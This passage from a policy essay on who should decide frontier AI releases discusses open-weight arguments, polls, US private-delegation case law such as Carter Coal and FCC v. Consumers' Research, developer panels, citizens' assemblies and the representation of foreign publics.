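Some developers of open-weight models reject both options and argue for spreading the technology as widely as possible. Zuckerberg presents broad access as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* quotes him as saying that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Published weights do give more people control over how they use AI, but the company still decides alone whether to publish, and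 the people the release might harm have no vote. Zuckerberg's argument is a strong objection to a group restricting ordinary models but a weak case for releasing the first model with a dangerous new ability. Anthropic, which did not sign a letter supporting open weights in the summer of 2026, says it has never advocated banning them, according to Willison.

In July, Altman said that developers needed a way to control the pace that nobody would see as regulatory capture or collusion, according to *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. In September he said the two worst outcomes were loss of human control and control by a few people, companies or countries. But 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* reports that he also wanted the leading developers to set up a standards body even without the government. A body that those developers controlled would look like collusion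 however good their intentions, so outsiders would need real power within it.

Altman also opposes licensing for models a generation or two behind the frontier, even if some bad things happen as a result, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). His position fits the distinction between reversible and irreversible harm fairly well. But an older model is safe to leave unlicensed only if its dangerous abilities are already widely available or defenders have had time to prepare.

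### What people tell pollsters

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Later that year, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project reported that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development, and that 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

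These answers show support for independent testing under public rules, but neither poll covered whether rival developers should have a veto. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed. People also find it easier to support "rules" when a survey doesn't mention the drawbacks.

### When a private body can hold public power

A voluntary group of developers raises no constitutional problem in the United States, because it has no public power. It would raise one if Congress made its votes binding on everyone.

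The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Under a 1935 law, the companies that mined most of the country's coal could agree on working hours with representatives of most of its miners, and the agreement then bound every other mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. A law that forbade anyone to publish model weights unless four frontier developers agreed would have the same defect.

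Congress then passed a second coal law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940. Since then, the main question has been whether a public body really controls the private one.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied this principle to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and a private company calculates how much is needed each quarter. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. It held that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps control because it appoints the private company's board, sets the rules the company must follow and can change its figures. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures count as approved. An appeals court had objected that the FCC almost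 never changed the figures.

This decision gives only limited support to a developers' panel. Estimating the cost of a subsidy is largely arithmetic, whereas blocking a competitor's product is a judgment that benefits those who decide to block it. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Congress could not give Amtrak, the passenger railway, regulatory power over the freight railways it competed with for use of the track.

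FINRA, the brokers' regulator, works within these limits because the SEC must approve its rules and can review its penalties afresh. Even so, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion could have destroyed the firm, and winning later would not have restored it. The court let the rest of FINRA's case continue.

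The court was protecting a company, but its concern with irreversible harm suggests a sensible design for AI releases. A panel of developers and experts would make recommendations to a public agency with its own technical staff. A refusal could take effect at once while the agency reviewed it quickly, since a delayed model can still be released later. An approval would take effect only after the agency confirmed it. The agency should have to decide explicitly, because if a refusal became binding when the agency did nothing, the developers on the panel would in practice be regulating their competitor.

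### Which remedies would help

Public seats on the panel only matter if there are enough of them. Suppose four rival developers vote on a release and the group regards a false approval as 20 times as bad as a false refusal. With one or two public members, the best rule from the earlier calculation requires four approvals, which the developers can provide by themselves. With three public members, it requires five out of seven, so the developers need at least one public vote. FINRA goes further, with more public members than industry members on its board. Someone other than the developers must choose the public members, since people who owe their seats to the companies are unlikely to oppose them.

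Even with three public seats, any three developers can block a rival under the same rule. An appeal heard entirely by outsiders would address this. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help both the appeal panel and ordinary critics with little downside, provided that an independent member checks whatever the panel withholds.

The panel should also have an end date. If it lapsed after two or three years unless an elected legislature renewed it, outsiders would gain some of the power they now lack to remove its members. Renewal can become routine, though, and a panel that lapsed at a bad moment would leave every developer free to act alone. The legislature would need to start its review at least a year before the deadline.

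Citizens' assemblies could give the public a more direct say. In such an assembly, ordinary people drawn by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. AI companies have run several trials of this and related methods:

- Meta worked with Stanford University on two large deliberations. The first, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The second, in 2023, asked about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots.
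- In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the resulting rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on the company's and did equally well on language and mathematics.
- OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of gathering public views. The teams found that opinions often changed, sometimes from day to day, and that they had trouble reaching people with poor internet access.

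These trials show that large groups of ordinary people can produce usable rules for AI. But each company chose the subject and kept the final decision, and none asked participants whether to release a model. Government-run assemblies can have more influence. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on, unfiltered, the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly, but the government and parliament weakened many of them.

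An assembly is suited to deciding how many false refusals are worth accepting to avoid one false approval. This ratio largely determines the best voting rule, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of what it should be. If 60% of the public favoured a stricter rule, a random assembly of 100 people would start with a majority for it about 97% of the time. The members might change their minds after hearing the evidence, which is the purpose of holding an assembly. An assembly is much less suited to judging individual models, because it would be too slow and its members would depend on experts to explain the tests.

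Confirmation by government is the strongest remedy in principle, because voters can replace the government. In practice, it can be as closed as a private agreement. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026 after what the company called a green light from US leaders. The release followed weeks of talks with the commerce and treasury secretaries. The White House does not plan to publish its testing framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology on the government's intervention in June: "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." An official's approval adds legitimacy only if the official applies published criteria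 and gives reasons that a court can review.

### Who speaks for people abroad

A national authority can give its own voters a say, but a published model also affects people in other countries. Suppose a release would bring $4 billion in benefits, half of them to Americans, and $6 billion in expected damage, a fifth of it to Americans. An American authority that counted only its own citizens would see a gain of $0.8 billion and approve the release, although the world as a whole would lose $2 billion.

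Foreigners can also lose access without having a say, as they did in June 2026, when American export controls cut them off from Anthropic's newest models. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Cohere's Gomez had been planning for years for the possibility that a foreign government might do this. Gomez has an obvious interest in warning about this danger, since Cohere sells an alternative, but the controls showed that the danger was real.

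Even the proposals for slowing down, including the July statement by AI company employees, mainly address Washington. When Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September, he also wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei sought an American waiver, and nobody had asked Brussels for anything similar.

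People in other countries are unlikely to accept the US government as their representative. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

The British government has proposed using a wider forum, the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, and the European and African Unions represent many smaller countries there. But Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam have no seat, and some members' governments don't answer to voters. The group also works by consensus, so any member can hold up an agreement.

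The proposed compact would set principles and leave decisions about releases to others, so foreign governments would have a say in the general rules but not in particular cases. The Espoo Convention of 1991, which covers projects that might damage the environment across a border, is a possible model for including them in those cases. Before approving such a project, a country must notify and consult the countries the project might affect, and let their public comment on the same terms as its own. A licensing authority could do the same before allowing a company to publish the weights of a model with a dangerous new ability. Foreign governments would get a hearing and a reasoned reply, but they could not veto the release.

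Countries could also promise to compensate outsiders, which is one of the weaker substitutes for a vote that Goodin considered. A 1972 treaty makes a state liable for any damage its space objects cause on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and eventually received half. A similar rule for AI would give governments a financial reason to consider people abroad before they approve a release. Compensation could cover a damaged power grid, but not a catastrophe that cost more than any state could pay.
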